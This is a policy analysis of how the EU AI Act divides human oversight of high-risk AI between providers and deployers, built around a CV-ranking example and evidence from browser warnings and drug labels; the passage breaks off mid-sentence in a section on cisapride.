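# Can AI providers secure human oversight through instructions to deployers?

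## What the EU AI Act asks of providers and deployers

Human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system in use and can correct, override or stop it. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), in force since August 2024, requires such oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education, biometrics and law enforcement. AI that serves as a safety component in a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I can also be high-risk. The European Commission estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the European market are high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

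The Act divides oversight between providers and deployers. A provider is a company or body that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system under its own authority. Under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, people who use AI privately are not deployers. The deployer assigns someone to watch the system and step in if needed. That person is the overseer, though the Act has no short name for the role.

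The Act lets a provider meet part of its oversight duty by specifying written steps that the deployer must carry out, rather than relying on software alone. These steps go into the instructions for use, the document that explains what the product is for, what its limits are and how to use it safely. A written step succeeds only if it leads to effective oversight, in which the overseer notices wrong outputs and changes the outcome. Watching the screen and signing the forms does not guarantee this.

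### A tool that ranks CVs

Suppose a software company sells a CV-ranking tool to an employer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools usually work. The software extracts structured facts from each CV. It turns those facts and the job description into lists of numbers and scores each applicant by how closely the lists match (some tools ask a large language model for a recommendation instead). It then ranks the applicants and sends a shortlist of the top ones to a recruiter, who makes the final decision. In this example, the software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer and the recruiter is the overseer.

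A recruitment tool stays in the high-risk class even when a recruiter has the final say. Annex III lists systems that "analyse and filter job applications", and on 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the draft makes no exception for tools that leave the final decision to a person. The Commission took comments until 23 June, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported that the date of a final version was unclear. The guidelines cover which systems are high-risk, not how to oversee them.

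An employer can also become a provider, perhaps without noticing. According to Data Protection Report, this happens when the employer puts its own brand on another company's high-risk tool, substantially modifies a tool, or builds its own agent to sift CVs.

The weak point of a CV ranker is that nobody looks at the CVs it rejects. If a recruiter reads only the twenty CVs on the shortlist and never sees the other four hundred, nothing the recruiter reads will show that the tool wrongly marks down people with career gaps. Suppose the provider knows about this weakness and, in the instructions, tells the employer to have a recruiter read twenty of the rejected CVs with the scores hidden before closing a vacancy, and restore any applicant the tool should have kept. This rule is sensible and might take the employer an hour per vacancy.

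### Design before information

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system, a process of finding and reducing risks throughout the product's life. Paragraph 5, given in consolidated form on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, sets the order of remedies. The provider must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible. Where it cannot eliminate a risk, it must add suitable mitigation and control measures. Last, it must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

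For the CV tool, the provider should therefore first change the scoring so that career gaps no longer lower the rank. If some of the effect remains, the software could send a share of CVs with gaps to a person regardless of score. The provider should rely mainly on a paragraph in the manual only after these steps, because a design change reaches every user, including those who never open the manual.

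Article 9(5) also requires the provider to consider what knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the context in which the deployer will probably use the system. A company that sells its CV tool to small shops with no personnel department should therefore not write instructions that only a large organisation could follow. After these steps, the provider must still judge the remaining risk acceptable.

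Article 13 requires instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 13* page, though making them complete makes it harder to keep them concise. They must include the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect, foreseeable circumstances that create risks, the computing resources and maintenance the system needs, and, where relevant, how to handle its logs. Where appropriate, the provider must also include how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Point 3(d) adds the human oversight measures. The rule about the twenty rejected CVs is therefore one item in a long document, and Article 13 does not require the provider to put it near the front.

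Sometimes the provider does not know enough to write good instructions. Punzi and colleagues studied recruitment tools that run on another company's general-purpose model. They found that the tool's provider may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker, and that the deployer, who then lacks that information too, may be unable to maintain meaningful oversight.

### Built-in and deployer-implemented measures

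Article 14 is the main provision on oversight. Its first paragraph, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Paragraph 3 allows two types of oversight measure. Point (a) covers built-in measures, which the provider puts into the system before sale, such as a stop button or a required confirmation. Point (b) covers deployer-implemented measures, which the provider identifies before sale and the deployer carries out, such as the rule about rejected CVs.

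The provider could have built the same check into the tool. The software would pick twenty rejected CVs, show them without scores, and withhold the shortlist until the recruiter had recorded a decision on each. This is a hard stop, a design that blocks the next step until someone has done the required check. A recruiter in a hurry can still click "reject" twenty times in half a minute, which is compliance (she did what the system required) without effective oversight. But a hard stop does prevent people from skipping the check because they didn't know about it.

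The Act is probably best read as requiring a provider that could cheaply have built in an oversight check to have a good reason for putting it in the instructions instead. Article 14(3) allows "either one or both" types of measure, those built into the system and those left to the deployer, provided that they fit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Read alone, that wording would let a provider put most of the oversight in written instructions. Article 9(5) makes that choice harder to defend because it ranks design above information, and a hard stop is a matter of design, while a sentence in the manual is much closer to information. A provider could answer that Article 14(3) is the specific rule for oversight and that specific rules normally prevail over general ones. But Article 9(4) requires providers to consider how the requirements of the whole section, including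 Article 14, work in combination.

Article 14(4) describes what the overseer must be able to do once the system arrives. The provider has to supply it in such a way that the overseer can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and catch anomalies (the recruiter would need to know about the career gaps);
- remain aware of automation bias;
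- interpret the output correctly, for instance by knowing whether a score of 82 against 79 means anything;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or halt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes to rest in a safe state. For a CV ranker that presumably means that the applications wait unsorted and no rejection letters go out.

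Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine misses. In hiring, a recruiter can advance a poor candidate because the score is high, or overlook a good one because the tool never showed her the name. Experiments have found the bias in fields from medicine to personnel selection, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that aviation researchers documented it long before current AI.

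Article 14(4) requires the provider to *enable* the overseer to do these things, but it does not require her to do them. The Act also does not generally prescribe a procedure, except for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match.

### What the employer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out duties for deployers. Paragraph 1 requires them to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system in accordance with its instructions. Paragraph 2 requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people the necessary support. An employer would breach paragraph 2 if it assigned the review of rejected CVs to an intern who has never hired anyone and has no power to reinstate a candidate.

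Paragraph 3 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The provider can specify that a trained recruiter reads twenty CVs, but the employer decides how many recruiters it has, how many vacancies each of them handles and what targets they work to. Those decisions largely determine whether anyone reads the CVs.

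Paragraph 5 requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when people use it as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. The paragraph also calls for reports back to the provider "where relevant". A provider could learn from such a report that nobody has time to review the twenty CVs its instructions call for, but only if the employer includes this.

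None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the new date for Annex III systems, including the CV tool, is 2 December 2027. Annex I systems follow on 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26.

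Article 111(2), reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, also exempts high-risk systems already on the market at the starting date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer that starts using a CV ranker in the autumn of 2027 could therefore use it for years without any duty under Article 26, as long as the provider does not significantly change its design.

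### Six steps from the page to the outcome

A written measure has no effect until people act on it. Six steps separate the provider's sentence about rejected CVs from an applicant getting a second look, and a failure at any one of them defeats the measure. The last column of the table shows how many of 1,000 employers remain after each step, assuming that nine in ten of those remaining succeed each time.

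| Step | What has to happen | Employers left |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The instructions reach the recruiter and do not stop at the purchasing department | 900 |
| Read | She reads as far as the oversight measures | 810 |
| Understood | She grasps that the scores must stay hidden, and why | 729 |
| Feasible | She has the time, access to the rejected CVs and the power to restore someone | 656 |
| Carried out | She reads twenty CVs for every vacancy, including in the busy months | 590 |
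| Effective | She recognises the wrongly rejected applicants and puts them back | 531 |

If each of six steps in a chain succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 53 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of six is 0.531). For the whole chain to succeed 90 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 98.3 percent of the time.

These figures are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes that an employer that fails at one step is no more likely than others to fail at the next. That is unlikely in practice, because a firm too stretched to read the instructions is probably too stretched to follow them. The measure works in 90 percent of cases if the same hundred firms fail at every step, but in only 40 percent if no firm fails more than once. The 53 percent figure lies between these extremes, and the true figure rises further above it as the failures become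 more concentrated in the same firms.

A hard stop leaves fewer steps that can fail. The software shows the recruiter the twenty CVs whether or not she has received or read any instructions, and it withholds the shortlist until she responds. This largely takes care of three steps (received, read, carried out). If each of the other three succeeds 90 percent of the time, all three succeed about 73 percent of the time. The hard stop cannot give the recruiter time, comprehension or judgement.

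Some industries use human factors validation, which tests whether real users can carry out instructions before anyone relies on them. The AI Act comes close to requiring this but does not. Article 9(6) obliges providers to test their systems to identify the most appropriate risk management measures, and a strict regulator could read that as covering written measures too. But the same paragraph refers to the system performing consistently and does not mention the people who will oversee it.

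### Must the employer carry out the measure at all?

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that providers must specify oversight measures that deployers have no obligation to implement. The paper is about AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many actions of their own with little supervision. It accepts that deployers must follow the instructions for use, but argues that this general obligation "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms". It describes the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) as passive observation, plus suspension when a risk appears, and notes that the content of this duty depends on what the provider wrote. On its reading, the only explicit duty about oversight is to assign it to competent people.

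The text of the Act gives a fairly strong reply. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions to include the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) directly obliges the deployer to use the system in accordance with those instructions. An employer that ignores the rule about rejected CVs therefore breaches Article 26(1). Article 26(2) also binds the deployer directly, however sparse the provider's instructions are. Even the concession in Article 26(3) supports this reading. It protects the deployer's freedom to organise resources "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's measures, which makes little sense unless the deployer has a duty to implement them.

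The reply is most convincing for simple measures. The doubt that Gardhouse and colleagues raise has more substance if the provider of a fleet of agents instructs its customers to set up a monitoring room staffed around the clock. That looks more like an order to build a second product than a rule for using the first. Article 26(1) requires "appropriate" measures, and a deployer could argue that a monitoring room is disproportionate. Courts cannot settle the point until the duties apply.

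For agents, it is also unclear what a written measure could sensibly contain. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving every action would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, she may discover a harm after it has happened. They propose that she set out rules, constraints, values and conditions for referring matters back to her before the agent starts, then inspect its logs and revise the rules for the next round. An instruction to review each action would fail at the fourth step of the chain, feasibility. But the alternative moves much of the writing to the deployer, because only the research leader knows which correspondents may see unpublished work. The provider can tell her to write such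 rules and perhaps give her a template.

### Who answers for automation bias

The Act deals with the overseer's own weaknesses in a single phrase about remaining aware of automation bias. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the duty does not match the causes of the bias. Article 14 obliges the provider to enable awareness, and the provider controls the interface and the wording of the instructions. But psychologists also trace automation bias to tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, the social environment and whether people have to answer for their decisions, and the deployer controls much of that. A recruiter who has to fill fifteen vacancies by Friday will rely on the system's ranking of candidates, however well the manual describes the danger.

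They think the deployer may still have a duty to address automation bias. Article 26(2) requires competence, training and support without mentioning automation bias, but they find it plausible to read those words in light of Article 14. A deployer would then have to take awareness measures for every cause of the bias that it controls. The Act's wording does not compel this interpretation.

They also expect some providers to think they can meet their own duty by putting a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. They argue that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a provider who never finds out whether its warning had any effect has made the requirement meaningless. The argument is persuasive, but a provider could still reply that Article 14(4)(b) refers only to being aware, and that a recruiter can be aware of a bias and still be subject to it.

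Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should oblige companies to reduce automation bias itself, and find reasons for caution. Scientists are still unsure what causes this bias in high-risk uses of AI or how to correct it. Pressure to resist the AI's outputs can also lead people to overcorrect and overrule outputs that were right. In hiring, a recruiter who did this would put weak applicants back in contention at the expense of stronger ones, who also have rights.

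Proof is another obstacle. One bad decision is weak evidence, since people make mistakes for many reasons, and recreating an oversight process as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine working conditions, including the time stamps on decisions. Twenty rejections in thirty seconds, for example, would suggest that the recruiter barely reviewed the applications. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, which helps if the logs record the recruiter's actions as well as the software's.

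Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 percent of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate of 30 percent is only 75 percent of the men's rate of 40 percent, so the tool misses the target. With numbers this small, one more woman on the shortlist would have made the rates equal. The recruiter may look at the seven names and decide that the selection was fair, and she may be right under EU discrimination law, which relies more on context than on statistical thresholds. An investigator would find it hard to tell whether she deferred to the tool or used her own judgement.

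### Checklists and tests

Authorities and auditors will have to decide whether a given arrangement meets the law. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has received adequate training and a warning about the tendency to trust the system too much, and that the system has a stop button. Or a researcher can run an empirical test in which overseers monitor the system for a set period, and record whether they detect faulty outputs and whether they intervene and override decisions when they should.

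A checklist and a test can lead to opposite conclusions because the checklist covers the conditions for oversight, while the test measures its results. Suppose the employer's recruiters have all attended the training and read the notice about automation bias, and the button for restoring an applicant works. The employer would pass the audit. But if a researcher then put twenty strong CVs in the rejected pile of a trial vacancy, the recruiters might restore only four. An experienced team with no training certificates might restore seventeen and fail the audit.

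Langer and colleagues explain that human oversight is hard to test, which complicates the choice between tests and checklists. A good test needs people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and nobody has settled whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. Testers also need to know which outputs are wrong, which is simple when they have planted the CVs themselves but much harder when they are judging fairness. Checklists are difficult too, because an auditor can always demand another item or a more specific one. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can justify it afterwards as the best one possible.

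As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and turning to a test when the checklist gives no clear result. That would miss the worst case. For the recruiters who restored four CVs out of twenty, every box was ticked, so the checklist would not have prompted a test. A better trigger would be evidence from daily use, such as a year of vacancies in which no recruiter restored a CV.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the concrete standards. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the standards for high-risk systems should arrive in the fourth quarter of 2026, and that delays in writing them were a key reason for postponing the duties. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. In December 2025, a guide by the Spanish AI authority, AESIA (2025), still referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and oversight. DIN published the separate draft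 in Germany on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with a public enquiry until 7 October, so it is not yet final. DIN describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

Its table of contents, which DIN has published, goes further than the Act in two places. One part, on deployer-implemented measures, has clauses on the conditions for using them and on "Limitations on residual risk". If the final text caps the risk that a provider may leave to such measures, the ranking in Article 9(5) would become somewhat more binding. Another part separates awareness of automation bias from testing for it, although the two clauses together take up less than a page. If the standard includes a real testing requirement, a provider that follows it could no longer just add a paragraph to the manual, but would have to find out how recruiters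 use the system's ranking of candidates.

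## Warnings on products and in web browsers

Researchers who study product warnings describe how they work as a series of steps, much like the six between a provider's instruction and a second look at an applicant, and have tested these steps on large numbers of people. Most warnings are meant to prompt one simple act, such as putting on gloves or leaving a website. Rereading twenty CVs takes much more effort, so whatever makes warnings fail will probably make many oversight measures fail too.

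### Where people drop out

*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes the standard account of how warnings work, the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model. A source sends a warning through a channel, such as a label or a manual. The receiver has to notice it, keep reading, understand it, believe it and feel motivated to act on it before the final stage, behaviour. If the message fails at one stage, it may never reach the next.

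For the CV-ranking tool, the provider is the source and the instructions for use are the channel. A recruiter could read and understand the rule about rejected CVs but not believe it, because she has used the tool for two years and never seen it make a mistake. She would not have seen one, since she never sees the CVs it rejects. Or she could believe the rule but lack the motivation to follow it, because the check takes an hour and her manager counts filled vacancies. C-HIP ends at compliance, so it does not cover whether a recruiter who does the check recognises the applicants the tool should have kept.

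Wogalter and colleagues report that people who know a product well notice its warnings less, see less danger in it and are less likely to comply. But people who have been injured by a product, or know someone who has, intend to be more careful. A recruiter is unlikely to have such an experience, because she rarely hears what became of an applicant she never saw.

Wogalter and colleagues also recommend four parts for the wording: a signal word such as "warning", the hazard, its consequences and what to do about it. The last three should be explicit, so "Severe lung injury can result" is better than a vague mention of injury. By this standard, a manual that tells recruiters to remain aware of automation bias is a poor warning because it leaves out the consequence and the remedy. A better version would read: "This tool ranks people with career gaps too low. If you read only the shortlist, you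 will reject good applicants without seeing them. Read twenty rejected CVs with the scores hidden."

### Noticing a label and acting on it

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) is a meta-analysis that pools 243 effect sizes from 66 earlier articles. Each effect size is a correlation (r) between a label and an outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The results depend on what the label is for.

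| Aim of the label | Attention | Comprehension | Recall | Judgement | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use less of the product, or stop | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Use the product safely | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

Suppose that half of a group sees a label and that half of the whole group acts as the label advises. With an r of 0.18, 59 percent of those who saw the label act that way, compared with 41 percent of those who didn't. With an r of 0.39, the figures are about 70 and 30 percent.

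An oversight instruction belongs in the second row, since it asks people to keep using a product, but more carefully. That is fairly good news for providers. But researchers find behaviour hard to measure. Wogalter and colleagues note that cost and risk rule out compliance studies in many situations, perhaps most, and that some researchers instead ask people what they intend to do. The behaviour that researchers observe may therefore lean towards quick, easy acts. Newer work has the same problem. UNC Lineberger, a cancer centre in North Carolina, announced a meta-analysis of 24 studies of e-cigarette warnings under a headline about interest in vaping and intentions to quit, neither of which shows whether people quit.

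The 2017 meta-analysis also found that labels had a stronger effect (0.49) when other communication had prepared people for them, and that how often people saw a label had only a weak effect (0.12). An employer would probably gain more by explaining the career-gap problem in training than by repeating the same paragraph on every screen.

### Effort and placement

Effort affects compliance even when the danger is plain. In a 1988 experiment, people doing a chemistry task read a warning telling them to wear a mask and gloves, and fewer complied when doing so took more effort. They were also more likely to comply if another person in the room did, and less likely if that person didn't. Getting a mask takes far less effort than an hour of reading, which the recruiter has to repeat for every vacancy.

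Placement can make a warning much harder to miss. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment in which 98 percent of participants noticed a warning on the filing cabinet they were working with. They also cite studies in which noticing, recall and compliance increased when people had to handle the warning before they could use the product. The evidence on where to put a warning within a set of instructions is mixed, with some studies supporting the beginning and others the step where the danger arises.

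Software can interrupt users with a warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory study in which 60 people checked e-mail that included fake shopping messages, and those who followed the links saw a browser warning. Of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, which let them continue without responding, 90 percent fell for the attack. Internet Explorer's active warning, which interrupted them, reduced this to 45 percent, and nobody who saw Firefox's active warning fell for the attack. Many chatbots also have a passive warning, in small print under the text box, that the AI can make mistakes. This warning stays the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so it cannot help users tell which answers are wrong.

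### Twenty-five million browser warnings

Participants in laboratory studies may have ignored warnings partly because they were in a laboratory. In one study, more than 40 percent said that the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Laboratory studies had convinced many security experts that people ignore warnings.

Akhawe and Felt instead recorded what people did on their own computers, using statistics from users who had agreed to share them. Between late April and early July 2013, they counted 25,405,944 warnings of three types in Chrome and Firefox. Malware warnings concern sites that may install harmful software, and phishing warnings concern sites that trick people into giving away passwords. SSL warnings appear when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity, because an attacker is intercepting the connection or, much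 more often, because someone has set up the site badly. All three types filled the page and let the user continue to the site.

| Warning | Browser | Times shown | Users who clicked through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Firefox | 2,163,866 | 7.2% |
| Malware | Chrome | 6,040,082 | 23.2% |
| Phishing | Firefox | 100,004 | 9.1% |
| Phishing | Chrome | 386,350 | 18.0% |
| SSL | Firefox | 10,976 | 33.0% |
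| SSL | Chrome | 16,704,666 | 70.2% |

(The counts cover all versions of each browser. The percentages come from the standard version, except that the Firefox SSL figure comes from a test version.)

Most users therefore obeyed five of the six warnings. They also obeyed malware and phishing warnings, which are nearly all correct, more often than SSL warnings, many of which are false alarms.

Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users, and accuracy does not explain the gap. Part of it may come from how the browsers counted. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to continue to a site, while Chrome asked again every time. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspect site and visits another nine times. Chrome would record nine click-throughs in ten warnings (90 percent), and Firefox one in two (50 percent), for the same behaviour.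 Override rates in a log can mislead in the same way when they are used to judge oversight.

### What redesign changed

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) showed some Chrome users a copy of the Firefox warning. The click-through rate fell from 67.9 to 56.1 percent. They estimated that design explained between a third and a half of the gap in click-through rates between the browsers. Adding pictures to the Chrome warning barely changed the rate, which was 68.9 percent with a drawing of a policeman staring at the user and 66.5 percent with a drawing of a criminal.

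Extra clicks also had little effect. The copied warning took two clicks to get past, and 98 percent of the people who made the first click also made the second. The real Firefox warning had a third step, a pop-up with technical details about the error, and about 15 percent of users turned back there. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision when they see a warning, and that another click is unlikely to change it. Asking the recruiter to write down a reason for each rejection at the CV tool's hard stop might therefore prompt more thought than requiring twenty clicks, though it would also take longer.

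A year later, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, reported on a complete redesign of Chrome's warning. They cut the jargon, brought the text down to about a sixth-grade reading level, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". In a test, 30.9 percent of users stayed away from the site with the old warning, 32.1 percent with the new text in the old layout, and 58.3 percent with the new text in the new layout. When Google released the new warning to everyone, the figure rose from 37 to 62 percent, and it was still 61 percent several months later.

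The redesign improved behaviour because it made the recommended choice obvious even to people who misunderstood the danger. The team asked people what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking e-mail, and had them choose between a hacker reading the e-mail and the computer getting malware. Only 49.2 percent of those who saw the new text picked the first answer, which was correct, and they would have done as well by guessing. The other browsers' texts did worse, at 36 to 39 percent.

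This design is hard to copy for human oversight. A browser maker can colour the safe button blue because leaving the site is always the cautious choice. The provider of a CV tool does not know which of the twenty rejected applicants deserves an interview; if it did, it could correct the ranking. A bright "restore" button would lead the recruiter to restore more applicants, including some who don't deserve an interview. The provider can use this kind of design to get the recruiter to open the CVs, but she has to judge them herself.

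### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. It can start quickly. Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember* (2016), cite an experiment in which Anderson and colleagues repeatedly showed security messages to people in a brain scanner. Participants' visual processing of a message decreased after a single exposure and showed a large drop after thirteen.

Akhawe and Felt's timings fit this pattern. The most common SSL error in Chrome was an untrusted issuer, meaning that nobody the browser trusts had vouched for the site. Users clicked through 81.8 percent of these warnings, about half the time within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, a rarer error, they clicked through 57.4 percent, about half the time within 2.7 seconds.

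One remedy is to vary the warning. Wogalter and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw several rotating warnings on alcohol labels knew more about the hazards than people who saw a single label. This result doesn't show whether anyone drank less. The other remedy is to show fewer warnings. Weinberger and Felt varied how long Chrome stored a user's decision to continue to a site, and measured responses to 1,614,542 warnings. Users obeyed 56 percent of warnings when Chrome stored the decision only until the end of the browsing session, 70 percent when it stored the decision for a week, and 75 percent when it stored the decision for three months.

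Some of this gain is probably the counting effect from the Firefox example, since a longer memory removes repeat click-throughs from the total. Weinberger and Felt also tracked a "regret rate", the share of people who had once overridden a warning but obeyed it when the browser showed it again. The rate rose from 16 percent with the shortest memory to 26 percent with the longest, which suggests that a longer memory preserved more mistakes. Google chose a memory of one week.

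*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users at the moment they encountered a real warning. They gave many different reasons for obeying or ignoring it, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. That is plausible for browsers, because most Chrome users in 2015 saw at most one SSL warning a month. A hospital nurse may hear far more alarms than that in one shift, so the finding may not apply to hospital alarms.

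Google has since deliberately kept warnings rare. For years Chrome put a passive "Not Secure" label on sites that use HTTP, the older, unencrypted way of loading a page. In October 2026 it began asking every user for permission before connecting to such a site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people can overlook the label, and it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* that Chrome asks again about a site only if the user has not visited it for at least two weeks. Nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, and fewer than 1 percent see three or more.

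Google could do this only because most of the hazard had already gone. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that encrypted connections grew from 30–45 percent of page visits in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020. Google also asked the companies with the most unencrypted traffic to switch, and exempted private addresses, such as those of home routers, where the risk is lower. Article 9(5) of the AI Act similarly requires providers to reduce risks before warning about those that remain.

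### When ignoring a warning makes sense

People who ignore warnings may be making a reasonable choice. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made the best-known version of this argument in 2009. Following security advice takes every user some effort every day, while only a few users ever suffer the attack it would prevent. If the total effort is worth more than the losses it avoids, users are right to reject the advice. Akhawe and Felt partly agree, writing that clicking through false SSL warnings may be "safe and rational".

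The argument is that obeying a warning is worthwhile if p × L is greater than c, where p is the probability that the warning is correct, L is the loss from ignoring a correct warning, and c is the effort of obeying. Suppose that one warning in 10,000 signals a real attack and that obeying takes five minutes. Obeying would be worthwhile only if an attack would take up more than 50,000 minutes of the user's time, or about 21 weeks of full-time work.

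The Chrome redesign counts against the idea that users work this out. The new layout nearly doubled the share of people who obeyed the warnings without making the warnings more accurate. If those who clicked through had weighed the odds, a blue button should not have changed so many decisions. But this does not show that the redesign left users better off, because Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings in their experiment signalled real attacks. Many of the people who turned back may have given up a harmless visit. Herley could therefore still be right about the burden that warnings place on users, even if he is wrong about how users think.

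The same arithmetic applies to checks on AI output. Suppose 2 percent of the CV tool's rejections are wrong. A recruiter who reads twenty rejected CVs at random then has about a 33 percent chance of finding at least one wrongly rejected applicant (1 minus 0.98 to the power of 20). About two checks in three will find none, and after a few months she may conclude that the rule wastes her time. The provider could help by selecting CVs that are more likely to have been wrongly rejected, such as those of applicants with career gaps who only just missed the shortlist. If 10 percent of those rejections were wrong, the chance of finding at least one among twenty would rise to about 88 percent.

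Oversight also differs from Herley's case in who bears the loss, which makes neglect more likely. A web user who ignores a warning risks her own password, whereas a recruiter who skips the check saves an hour and the loss falls on an applicant who never finds out. The recruiter's own loss, L, is close to zero unless the employer or the law imposes a consequence for skipping the check.

### From consumers to trained staff

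Unlike the maker of a consumer product, an employer can provide training, set aside time and supervise the work. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) applies the model to employees and treats warnings as one of several ways to control a hazard. Wogalter and colleagues give the example of power plant operators, who learn in advance how to respond to each alarm because nobody could work out a complex response from the few words on a warning. The chemistry experiment also suggests that people follow their colleagues' example, so if the senior recruiter skips the rejected CVs, the new one probably will too.

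Expertise alone does not ensure that people heed warnings. Akhawe and Felt treated the use of Linux or a test version of a browser as a rough sign of technical skill. Linux users clicked through 34.8 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and Akhawe and Felt did not check how skilled these users were. Still, people who know a system well may feel entitled to override its warnings, and they will sometimes be right.

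Legal duties affect motivation. Once Article 26 applies, an employer that ignores the provider's oversight measures will risk a penalty and can pass that pressure on to the recruiter. But clicks are the easiest thing for an employer to verify, so the duty could greatly increase compliance without improving the recruiter's judgement.

The browser results are also weaker evidence about written instructions than they seem, because every one of these warnings was a built-in measure. Each appeared on the screen at the moment of danger, and the user had to respond before going on. The link to a fuller explanation was the closest thing to a manual. Chrome users clicked on it in 1.6 percent of SSL warnings, and none of the Firefox users in the study opened the technical details.

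## Drug labels: contraindications and required blood tests

Drug labels resemble a provider's written instructions more closely than browser warnings do, because doctors have to remember what a label requires and apply it when they aren't looking at it. In the United States, the manufacturer writes the label, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the doctor decides what to prescribe. A label lists contraindications, which are illnesses or other medicines that make the drug too dangerous for a patient. For the most serious risks, the FDA requires a boxed warning, its strongest warning, and the manufacturer often sends doctors a "Dear Doctor" letter.

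Regulators have relied on drug labels for decades, and researchers can use insurers' records to check whether doctors followed them. However, American doctors may generally prescribe against a label, whereas Article 26(1) of the AI Act will require deployers to follow the provider's instructions.

### Cisapride and its contraindications

Cisapride, a heartburn drug, reached the US market in 1993 and turned out to cause life-threatening heart rhythm disturbances in some patients. According to *Inappropriate prescribing of a popular heartburn drug continues despite FDA regulatory action*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, those at risk included people with certain illnesses and people taking the antibiotic erythromycin, which interferes with how the body breaks down cisapride. In June 1998 the FDA contraindicated the drug for all these patients through an expanded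 boxed warning and a letter from the manufacturer.

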